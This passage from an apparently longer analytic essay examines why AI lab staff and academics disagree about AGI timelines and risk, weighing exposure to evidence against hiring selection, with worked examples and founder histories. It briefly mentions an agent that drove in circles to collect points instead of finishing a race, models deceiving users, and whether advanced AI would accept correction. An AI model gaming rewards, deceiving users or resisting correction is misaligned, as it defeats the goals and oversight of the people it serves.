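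The experiment has flaws. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. More importantly, METR attracts people who already take AI risk seriously, so their reaction is weak evidence about how a sceptical professor would react. The change also concerned the pace of research, not the level of danger. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

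Several outsiders then changed their minds after reading only the public version. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had written that its timelines had barely moved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At the time, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such AI would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

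Published evidence had changed the same people's forecasts before. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because models were completing longer programming tasks. In January, Cotra had predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours about half the time. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

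These cases support the idea that evidence changes people's timelines, but they weaken the claim that someone has to work at a lab to see that evidence. They are also a biased sample, because people who revise a forecast dramatically are more likely to write about it than people who read METR's assessment and didn't change their minds.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known researcher to have changed his mind. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had worked part-time at Google for ten years and had only just resigned, though people often cite him as an academic who changed his mind independently of the labs. Still, the reasons he gave did not depend on confidential information. He had come to think that digital systems have a basic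 advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it. A Google model that could explain why jokes were funny had also impressed him, and Google had published examples of this the year before.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the same award, is a cleaner case because he had no job at a frontier lab. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He attributed the change to ChatGPT and its successors, and later wrote about how hard it was to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. His case shows that public evidence can be enough to change an expert's mind. But exposure alone does not explain why thousands of other professors used ChatGPT that winter and drew milder conclusions.

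Academics who joined labs should be the most useful cases, but few left a clear record of their views from before and after. Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University, looks like a case of selection, because he was already concerned when he joined Anthropic. In 2021 he had published a paper that warned colleagues against understating what language models could do, in part because of the risks from more advanced AI. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years on safety research at OpenAI, starting in 2022. In March 2023, while still there, he wrote an essay called "Why am I not terrified of AI?" He worked with lab researchers and had some of their access, but he remained much less worried than the field's best-known pessimists, which shows that time inside a lab doesn't reliably produce a high risk estimate.

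### What academics see instead

The exposure explanation treats academics' views as a reasonable response to different evidence. Most university groups cannot afford to train a large model. They work with smaller ones, which may lack the abilities that impress insiders, or with commercial products whose training they cannot inspect. A company can also get more out of the same model by using more computation to run it. In the post that Mowshowitz quoted, Wildeford estimated that companies use something like 10,000 times as much computation to run models as outsiders do.

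The pace of progress also looks different to people who see only released models. Mowshowitz conceded that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. Only the internal models made a general acceleration clear. A professor who plotted the public data correctly in October 2026 could therefore have missed the acceleration.

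Academics also have experience that insiders lack. A roboticist regularly sees machines fail at simple tasks, such as holding a cup. A statistician who works with hospitals sees models fail on records that are very different from benchmark data. METR's central figure covers well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far it applied to broader abilities, so the roboticist's doubts may be as well founded as the engineer's confidence. Each could be generalising from the part of AI she knows best.

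Late access explains the views of some academics better than those of others. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Sweden, has warned about advanced AI for years. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026), he reacted to METR's assessment by calling for an almost immediate emergency stop. He saw the new evidence at the same time as every other professor, so access does not explain why his views differ from those of most of them.

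### Can a few months' lead explain a gap of decades?

The lead that Buck estimates seems too short to explain how much insiders and academics disagree. If insiders know in March what everyone else will know by mid-May, academics should hold roughly the views that insiders held ten weeks earlier. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. Even at that unusually fast rate, a lead of 2.5 months would explain a gap of less than three years. Explaining the 18-year gap in AI Impacts' older collection of predictions would take a lead of about 17 months.

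One reply is that a small piece of information can matter a lot if it concerns the rate of progress. If a researcher believes that human-level AI is 40 years away at the current pace, and then learns that the pace has permanently doubled, her estimate falls to 20 years. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside forecaster described in advance how he might make this kind of change. He thought it very unlikely that AI had made Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked four times faster. But if he came to believe it, he tentatively expected to cut his median estimate of the time until automated coding from four years to about 1.3.

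This helps explain sudden gaps, such as the one that may have opened between Anthropic's staff and outside forecasters in the summer of 2026. It explains much less of a disagreement that has lasted since at least 2015, because secrets leak or become products. Academics, for example, have had years to learn whatever insiders knew about GPT-4.

A better reply is that exposure is mostly a matter of attention rather than secrecy. Insiders spend all day with the best models, while many academics encounter the same facts in headlines or in papers they have not yet read. This version fits Bengio, who changed his mind after using a public product, and it can explain a lasting gap. But it is harder to distinguish from selection, because people choose what to focus on, and those who already suspect that AI will soon be powerful follow it more closely.

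### From today's models to long-run danger

Knowing a lot about present systems may not help much in predicting what far more capable ones will do. An engineer can measure how often this year's model deceives its users, but no one has ever had a system that outperforms every human researcher and could be tested to see whether it would accept correction.

METR's assessment gives less support to claims that go further beyond research speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon being able to automate AI research, but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which progress then keeps accelerating without more computation. The doubling had ruled out the view that a shortage of computation would stop extra labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Whether humans could control the resulting systems is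 a further question, on which METR's figures on research speed provide little evidence.

Defenders of the exposure explanation can answer that danger depends partly on timing. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix faults, so someone who learns that AI will arrive sooner than she expected has some reason to raise her risk estimate. If staff keep correcting a fault and it keeps returning in stronger models, that is also relevant, though indirect, evidence about later ones. Both points are reasonable, but they support a moderate change and do not explain how one well-informed person arrives at 1% and another at 30%. Risk estimates must depend heavily on beliefs that no experiment at a lab has yet tested.

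### Evidence or colleagues?

A new employee also gets new colleagues, who have lunch with her, review her work, and talk about what will happen in 2028 as if it were already known. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay against taking such jobs, argues that long hours among people on similar pay damage a person's judgement about safety. This essay suggests that working at a lab makes people complacent, while other critics think it makes them alarmed. Either effect is plausible, depending on the team.

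METR may have seen such an effect among its own staff. In its survey about the value of AI at work, they gave lower estimates of the change due to AI than any other subgroup (METR, 2026). METR suspected that they were thinking of earlier research, including its own, on how people overestimate their gains from AI. If so, this shared knowledge made them cautious and may well have made them more accurate, so learning from colleagues is not in itself a mistake.

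The mistake is to count the same evidence many times. Suppose that a researcher averages the timelines of n equally reliable colleagues, and that the correlation between their errors is r. Their opinions are then worth this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 20 colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 1.9. If all 20 saw the same demonstration and discussed it together over lunch, their agreement may deserve little more weight than two independent opinions. It will feel like more to someone at the table, who hears 20 intelligent people reach the same conclusion. Academic departments have this problem too. A young professor whose colleagues all think AGI is a fantasy has probably heard one or two arguments many times.

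METR's visit to Anthropic gives some reason to think that evidence changes minds independently of time spent with insiders. The evaluators were there for weeks rather than years, still worked for METR, and could criticise Anthropic in public. But they also interviewed staff, so they heard the insiders' interpretation along with the data. Outside forecasters who read only the published version moved in the same direction, although many of them know one another and read one another's posts.

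## Selection: how job choice alone can produce the disagreement

Selection can make two groups disagree even if nobody sees new evidence or changes their mind. If people who already expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work at a frontier lab, its staff will, from their first day, have shorter timelines than professors.

### AI Impacts' argument

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* assumes that a person's timeline depends partly on what she knows about AI and also on other things, such as general optimism and her reading of the history of technology. People who start out optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. AI researchers should therefore predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned as much about AI, and AGI researchers should predict earlier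 dates still.

Job choice alone can produce the disagreement even if everyone's guess is unbiased. Suppose equally well-informed people each make an honest but noisy guess at the date of human-level AI. The guesses follow a normal distribution around the true date, with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the fifth of people with the earliest guesses go to work on AGI. Their median guess is the 10th percentile of the whole group, about 15 years too early. The median of everyone else is the 60th percentile, about 3 years too late. The two medians are about 18 years apart, the same as the gap AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. In reality, people sort into jobs less strictly than this, so the same gap would require a wider spread of guesses.

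AI Impacts used the gaps between groups' dates to put an upper limit on selection bias. The gap was 18 years between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and 50 years between the other AI researchers' median date and that of people outside the field. Wishful thinking and the planning fallacy could also have made the AGI researchers' dates earlier, and AI Impacts saw few obvious reasons for an effect in the opposite direction. It concluded that the bias from selection is probably no larger than the gap in each case.

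That reasoning puts an upper limit on the effect of selection only if no other large effect works in the opposite direction. AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could shift predictions either way. If working on AGI taught people how hard it is and made their predicted dates ten years later, selection would have to produce a gap of 28 years to leave one of 18. The comparison also misses any selection that the groups share, since everyone in the collection had cared enough to make a public prediction. The groups were also tiny, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from others.

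The argument also applies only to predictions that rest on personal judgement. If a forecaster follows an explicit procedure that other people can check, her temperament is less able to affect the result. AI Impacts thought that most AI predictions depended heavily on judgement.

In AI Impacts' data, the futurists' median date was 2031, slightly earlier than the AGI researchers' 2033. The futurists were not AI researchers, so their short timelines probably did not come from building AI systems. This favours selection over exposure. However, the data also include a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, which suggested that people in computer science had much the same views as other academics. Computing in general may therefore not attract optimists about AI, even if AGI research does.

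### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 new researchers, and 200 of them (the "believers") expect AGI within ten years. Frontier labs recruit 12% of the believers and 2% of the other 800, and everyone else goes into academia.

| | Believers | Others | Total | Share of believers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All new researchers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Frontier labs | 24 | 16 | 40 | 60% |
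| Academia | 176 | 784 | 960 | 18% |

A survey of the two groups would show a gap of 42 percentage points, even though nobody has changed their mind. Most believers work in academia, where they are a small minority.

The share of believers at the labs depends on the ratio between the two joining rates:

**odds of being a believer at a lab = odds in the whole group × (believers' joining rate ÷ others' joining rate)**

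The whole group has 200 believers and 800 others, so the odds of being a believer are 0.25. Believers are six times as likely as the others to join the labs, which raises the odds there to 1.5, or 60% of staff. The share would still be 60% if the labs recruited only 1.2% of believers and 0.2% of the others, because the ratio between those rates is also 6.

The formula also shows how strong selection would have to be to explain a real gap on its own. In Sacher and colleagues' comparison, 39% of the public and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. To produce that gap by selecting from the general public, Anthropic would have to recruit people who hold this view at about 16 times the rate of others. But Anthropic does not recruit from the general public, and if 70% of the people it might realistically hire already held this view, a ratio of just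 over 4 would be enough. Nobody has measured the actual share, so the poll is compatible with either strong or fairly modest selection.

Sorting changes the small group much more than the large one. The labs end up 40 percentage points above the original 20%, while academia ends up less than 2 points below it. AI Impacts made the same argument about AGI researchers and concluded that most of the bias should be among them, although other researchers should be slightly too pessimistic.

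Job choice doesn't change the average view of all 1,000 researchers. An observer's estimate of that average is distorted only when they hear from one group more than its size warrants. Someone who interviewed 20 people at the labs and 20 academics would conclude that 39% of researchers were believers, about twice the true figure. Real samples have often been lopsided in this way. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

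### Four filters

Before the public hears from an insider, she has applied for a job, got it, kept it and decided to speak. Her beliefs can affect her chance of getting through each step, and these effects multiply. If believers were only 1.6 times as likely as others to get through each step, they would be 6.6 times as likely to get through all four, slightly more than the ratio in the worked example.

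A researcher who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to apply to a company preparing for it to arrive by 2030, and she will think its shares are overpriced. This selection often begins years earlier, when students choose a doctoral subject.

A researcher who thinks AI may well kill everyone will probably avoid a job making it more capable, but may want one making it safer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, and the other 900 at 2%. Capabilities teams hire 1 researcher from the first group and 27 from the second, so their average estimate is 3%. Safety teams hire 6 from the first group and 3 from the second, so theirs is about 21%. The 963 who stay in academia average 4.7%. Capabilities staff are then less worried on average than academics, and safety staff are much more worried, although no one has gained new evidence.

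The most alarmed researchers may not apply for jobs at AI labs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Some people with that view might still join its safety team to try to prevent that, but others won't want to work there. Safety staff at labs could therefore be more worried than academics but less worried than safety researchers who refuse to work at a lab.

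**Who is hired.** Employers can select for beliefs without asking about them. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that, besides the interview question about money, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so. A candidate who believes that AI is close and dangerous can easily give a reason besides money for joining Anthropic, but this may be harder for one who expects slow, ordinary progress.

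Hiring for skills can select for beliefs about timelines too. Labs want people with experience of large models, and the researchers who chose to work on such models early probably expected scaling to succeed. Hiring can also select for risk estimates, since a safety team may prefer candidates who have published on how models fail, and a capabilities team's manager may hesitate to hire someone who thinks the next training run should not go ahead. The size of these effects is unknown because labs do not publish what their rejected candidates believed.

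A lab employee who decides that AGI is far away after all has less reason to put up with long hours and may return to a university, while a professor who decides it is close may move to a lab. These moves can create a gap in opinion between labs and universities even if working at a lab lengthens as many timelines as it shortens, because the people who stay will mostly be those whose timelines stayed short.

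The employees most worried about AI risk may be the first to leave a lab. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and on the day its shares began trading in November 2026, he spoke outside its headquarters to protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Resignations can also move worried people from one lab to another. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their departure presumably lowered the average risk estimate at OpenAI and meant that Anthropic's average was high from the start.

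Public predictions of human-level AI probably give earlier dates than researchers as a whole expect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect human-level AI within ten years tend to be more concerned about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. Publishers are also probably more interested in alarming claims. Finally, people are keener to state opinions they think others don't share, although this should favour very long timelines as well as very short ones.

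Some people who expect human-level AI to arrive late are never recorded as making a prediction. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will describe a 2050 without it, so a researcher collecting predictions will have nothing to record from them. A collection can include only one side even when the disagreement is explicit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. The collection of predictions that AI Impacts analysed included Kurzweil's view but not Kapor's.

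To estimate this publication bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which should be less biased because answering is easy, usually anonymous and the default once someone has agreed to take part. It very roughly estimated that median predicted dates were less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers comes from public statements, but publication bias can explain part of it only if the bias affects AGI researchers more than the others.

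Publicity probably favours extreme risk estimates, both high and low. An employee who resigns in alarm gets more news coverage than one who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and a professor who calls the whole idea nonsense is more quotable than a colleague who isn't sure. Worried employees who want to keep their jobs may say little, so the public may hear mainly from people who have left.

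### Who leaves universities

The best data on who changes jobs come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a working paper that the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in March 2026. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues matched academic publications to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021.

| | Earlier | Later |
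| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of AI researchers who work in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| Share of academics under 40 who move to industry each year | 4.4% (2010) | 6.6% (2021) |
| Annual earnings of the top 1% in industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Annual earnings of the top 1% in academia | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |

Earnings are in 2015 dollars. They include shares employees have received and options they have cashed in, but exclude options they still hold and later gains on their shares, so the industry figures are probably too low.

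Most of the AI researchers who leave academia for industry are young. In 2021, about 1.1% of academics aged 40 or over left, and those under 40 left at about six times that rate. AI researchers who moved to industry later earned 63% more than those who changed jobs within academia. Among scientists in general, the difference was 23%. Around 70% of the AI researchers who left were still in industry five years later.

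After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design that underlies today's language models, the share of young academics who moved each year to large, established firms (at least 1,000 staff and 20 years old) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share who moved to all other firms stayed at 2.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as established. If Akcigit and colleagues dated Google from its founding in 1998, it counted as established only from 2018, and some of the rise could come from its reclassification.

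Akcigit and colleagues recorded where people worked and what they earned, but not what they believed, so we cannot tell from their data whether researchers who left academia had shorter timelines than those who stayed. They also counted every employer outside higher education as "industry", and many of the researchers over 45 who left went into health care. Only a small share of the moves can have been to frontier labs, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

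People move often enough that selection could change academia's average view a good deal over a decade. If 6.6% of a group of young academics left each year, about half would have gone within ten years, leaving aside anyone who came back. Suppose the group began with 1,000 people, 200 of them believers, and that 160 believers and 340 others left. Believers would then make up 8% of those who remained, rather than the 18% in the worked example.

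Pay makes the effect of beliefs harder to predict. A 63% premium is a good reason to move whatever a person thinks about AGI, so high pay might attract many people with ordinary views. If the labs in the worked example used higher salaries to recruit 6% of the others instead of 2%, they would hire 48 of them and the same 24 believers, and the proportion of believers would fall from 60% to 33%. But paying in company shares might raise that proportion, since people who expect AI to transform the economy should value those shares most.

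Moving to industry also affects who takes part in surveys. Three years after leaving academia, AI researchers published about 65% fewer papers than those who had changed jobs within it. For AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited only published authors, so a researcher who joined a lab and stopped publishing was less likely to be invited. The survey may therefore underrepresent the people whom the labs have selected most strongly for their views.

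### Academics as a selected group

Staying at a university is also a choice, so we can't treat academics' views as a neutral baseline for measuring insiders' bias. A doctoral student who thinks that large language models will soon reach their limits can reasonably plan a 40-year career in another method. If she expected AGI in five years, she would have less reason to spend six years working toward a permanent post.

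The same four filters apply to universities. Sceptics about scaling may be keener to apply for university posts. The professors who hire them may prefer candidates who share their doubts, or at least their research interests. Colleagues who come to expect AGI soon can leave for a lab. Reporters who want a critical quotation call the professors with the firmest doubts. Selection also affects which views about danger are common in universities, but it doesn't necessarily leave them with calmer researchers. Some academics stay because they distrust AI companies, and they may be more worried than many of the people who left.

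Academia is large, so selection may have moved its average view only a little, as in the worked example. Selection can have a larger effect on smaller sceptical groups, such as the few professors who regularly tell the public that AGI is far away. They could be as unrepresentative of academia as a lab's staff is of the field. Selection may also affect surveys of professional forecasters. A generalist who became convinced that AI threatened humanity might well have quit forecasting to work on AI safety, leaving less worried colleagues to answer the next survey.

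### Selection and the truth

The main objection is that people may have chosen these jobs because they had already read the evidence correctly. Some researchers saw early that scaling worked, concluded that AI would improve quickly, and went where they could work on it. This is still selection, since their short timelines came before the job, but they formed those timelines by understanding the subject better than their colleagues did. AI Impacts conceded that it was hard to rule out expertise as a reason for AGI researchers' early dates. The wider field's forecasts moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is some evidence that researchers with short timelines had noticed something the majority had missed.

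The worked example can't show whether expertise or temperament drives the sorting, because the labs would end up with 60% believers either way. The 200 believers might have studied the scaling results while the other 800 ignored them, in which case the labs collect the better-informed researchers. Or they might have read the same papers as everyone else and been more excited by technology, in which case the labs collect researchers whose forecasts err on the early side.

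The 18-year gap probably reflects both better information and temperament, but no one has measured how much each contributes. If each accounted for half, AGI researchers' dates would be about nine years earlier than those of equally informed people without their optimism.

Selection can produce a majority view at a lab even if nobody learned anything there that supports it. In the example, 24 of 40 employees expect AGI within ten years, but all 24 expected it before they arrived. Anyone who already knew that 20% of new researchers held this view learns how the labs recruit from hearing that 60% of lab staff hold it, but learns nothing more about AGI. The 24 may still have had excellent reasons for their view, and some may have found more evidence since.

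People also bring more than one belief to a job. In the AI safety community, which supplied most of Anthropic's early staff, people who expected short timelines often also had high risk estimates. If a recruit from that community was right to expect rapid progress, that is only weak evidence for her view that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

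## What the founders of the leading labs believed and whom they hired

Some of the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote down their views on AI before large language models existed, so those views cannot have come from watching such models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021.

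### When they expected AI to arrive

Legg had the earliest and most precise timeline, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had formed it more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took it seriously enough to return to university, where he started a doctorate in AI in 2003, and he helped found DeepMind in 2010. His belief led him to the job, as the selection explanation predicts.

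Legg (2009) explained why he expected human-level AI within decades in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the year before DeepMind's founding. The fastest supercomputers had improved exponentially for 50 years, and neuroscientists were finding that the brain learns from rewards in much the way that some machine learning programs do. He concluded that computing power would probably not be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. He thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, gave 2028 as his average estimate, and was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

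All of this evidence was public, and other people who knew it expected AGI later. In a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, described in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median date for a 50% chance of AI passing a Turing test was 2040. Legg was predicting a different milestone, but his date seems to have been about a decade earlier than even the enthusiasts'. In the comments under Legg's post, Carl Shulman asked how he could be so confident when equally able people disagreed, and gave Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an example. Legg answered that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing had similar estimates to his. He added that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who bothered to study both subjects.

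Legg's date has hardly moved since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gives even odds for 2028, now for "minimal AGI", an AI agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. What he learned at DeepMind may have confirmed the estimate, and minimal AGI may be an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2009. But his timeline can't have come from working at DeepMind, because he already held it when he co-founded the company.

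OpenAI's founders wrote in their launch announcement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, but they soon formed a view about its cost. According to OpenAI's published timeline of its early emails, the founders learned in 2017, from a project to play the video game Dota, that they would need far more computation than they had imagined. That July, Sutskever wrote that they had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware." A large company can raise $10 billion, so Sutskever presumably didn't think AGI was a century away. The people surveyed at the 2009 conference had seen money as much less important. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion, because of a typing error in some copies), they changed their predictions by only a few years.

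Anthropic's founders based their timeline on experiments. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), some of them noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter, and that the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 several of them expressed the first pattern as scaling laws, and the team later led the work on GPT-3. They still thought progress might stall on problems such as logical reasoning or handling images as well as text. After models overcame several of these obstacles, most of the team became more convinced that rapid progress would continue. By 2023 they thought AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial revolution and could begin within a decade.

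That is a company's account of its own history, written after the models had succeeded. But the research record supports the order of events. OpenAI published the scaling laws paper in January 2020, and four of the paper's ten authors co-founded Anthropic a year later.

### What they were afraid of

In 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He had already alarmed at least one audience with a talk to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009, which ended with a slide about a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s (Wood 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*).

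By 2023 Legg sounded more hopeful. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. He thought later research had dealt with many of the difficulties people first foresaw, such as getting AI to understand human values. He had given no comparable figure before, so it is hard to say how much his view changed. But if the work did change his mind, it probably made him less worried about the danger rather than changing his view of when powerful AI would arrive.

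In February 2015, before he had an AI lab, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." One reader, commenting on a copy of the *OpenAI Email Archives*, pointed out that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, and had met Bostrom by the end of 2015. Another reader thought the emails suggested that people at this level mostly improvise.

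Two books from 2025 leave different impressions of how sincere Altman was. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao suggests that he echoed Musk's fears to win his support. Keach Hagey's biography, *The Optimist*, traces Altman's interest in AI back to his student days at Stanford. Both could be right, since he could have been interested in AI for years without fearing it. His emails to Musk can't settle whether he was sincere, because Musk already feared AI and Altman wanted his money.

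The founders of OpenAI also feared what people might do with AI. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes their arguments over how to avoid an AI "dictatorship". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI, although he had helped start OpenAI partly because he feared that Hassabis would gain such control. Someone can fear a dictator with an obedient AI and still think AI is unlikely to escape human control, so a recruit who shared OpenAI's founding worries did not necessarily have a high estimate of the risk that safety researchers discuss.

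Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were at Google when they helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on how learning systems might go wrong by accident. Later that year Amodei and Jack Clark, another future founder, described an OpenAI program that had learned to drive in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. So they had some evidence for their concern, though it came from small systems. In 2023 Anthropic still declined to commit to a risk estimate, and wrote that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible.

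### Why they built it anyway

A person who expects dangerous AI soon could campaign against it or refuse to work on it. All three groups of founders also believed, for different reasons, that building AI was better than abstaining.

Shane Legg believed that safety researchers need a real design to work on. The web page *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a post in which he criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he understood it, the institute believed that only a single coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, could produce safe AGI. He thought relying on one such project meant "almost certain failure". He preferred an organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and concentrate on safety once one of them began to succeed.

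On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." That email opens the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that came out through Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, gave a second reason to build AI. It said the company had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affected society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient."

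The charter also limited OpenAI's commitment to building AGI. OpenAI feared that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Such a project would typically have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quotes the charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

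Anthropic's reason was close to Legg's. Its founders argued that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak found this unpersuasive because the company did not discuss incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed AI up. This criticism only partly applies to Legg, who believed in building AGI before he had a company to gain from it, but who already wanted to build it by then.

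This third belief probably distinguishes lab staff from other worried researchers better than timelines or risk estimates do. Many safety researchers outside the labs expect powerful AI as soon as insiders do and fear it as much. But they think that nobody should be building it yet, or that useful research doesn't require a company that is building it.

### How the beliefs reached the staff

DeepMind's founders could not easily have found like-minded researchers by reading journals, and had to know them personally. Legg wrote in the comments under his 2009 post that most of the AGI researchers he knew left AGI out of their papers for fear that other academics would call them cranks. He met Hassabis when both were researchers at University College London, and in 2019 he recruited his former doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, overseeing recruitment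 was a significant part of Legg's job.

In interviews, Legg often told candidates how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to "see how they react to it." He told TIME that many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He was looking for people comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art, and did not say that they had to agree with him. Still, a candidate who thought AGI was nonsense would probably have done badly. These conversations could also change minds. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said that talking to Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

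OpenAI began by looking for talent. In emails reported by The Verge (2024), Altman described a "Manhattan Project for AI" with a founding team of seven to ten people, and he thought he could attract many of the 50 best researchers in the field. Brockman drew up his list of candidates with Yoshua Bengio's help, according to a 2016 article in Wired. Bengio had not yet changed his mind about timelines, so the list is unlikely to have favoured people with short timelines.

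But the candidates' beliefs probably mattered more when they decided whether to accept an offer. In December 2015 Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Anyone who chose a new non-profit over an established lab probably found the non-profit's purpose attractive, or at least not absurd.

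Once people had joined, OpenAI gave them reasons to take the mission seriously. Hao, who visited the company for MIT Technology Review, reported in 2020 that under its internal career ladder, OpenAI expected staff at one level to "understand and internalize" the charter, and more senior staff to hold their colleagues to it. Anthropic brings up its mission during hiring. It has advertised technical jobs for people who care about the effects of their work on society, and it asks applicants why they want to work there. Both practices favour people who are concerned about AI, but someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2060 could also be a strong applicant by these criteria.

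Some people who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders left. OpenAI said in a 2019 announcement that Musk had left its board in February 2018. The company had originally explained that Tesla's work on AI might create a conflict of interest, but emails it later published show that he had also tried and failed to gain control of OpenAI.

Accounts differ, too, on why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The former employees who spoke to Nolan stressed safety. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the cause was neither OpenAI's deal with Microsoft nor a dislike of selling products, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. Hao and Hagey also describe personal distrust and struggles over control. The more personal the split was, the less it sorted people by their estimates of risk. It almost certainly did not sort them by how soon they expected powerful AI, because those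 who left had led OpenAI's work on scaling and those who stayed continued it.

### An economic model of shared belief

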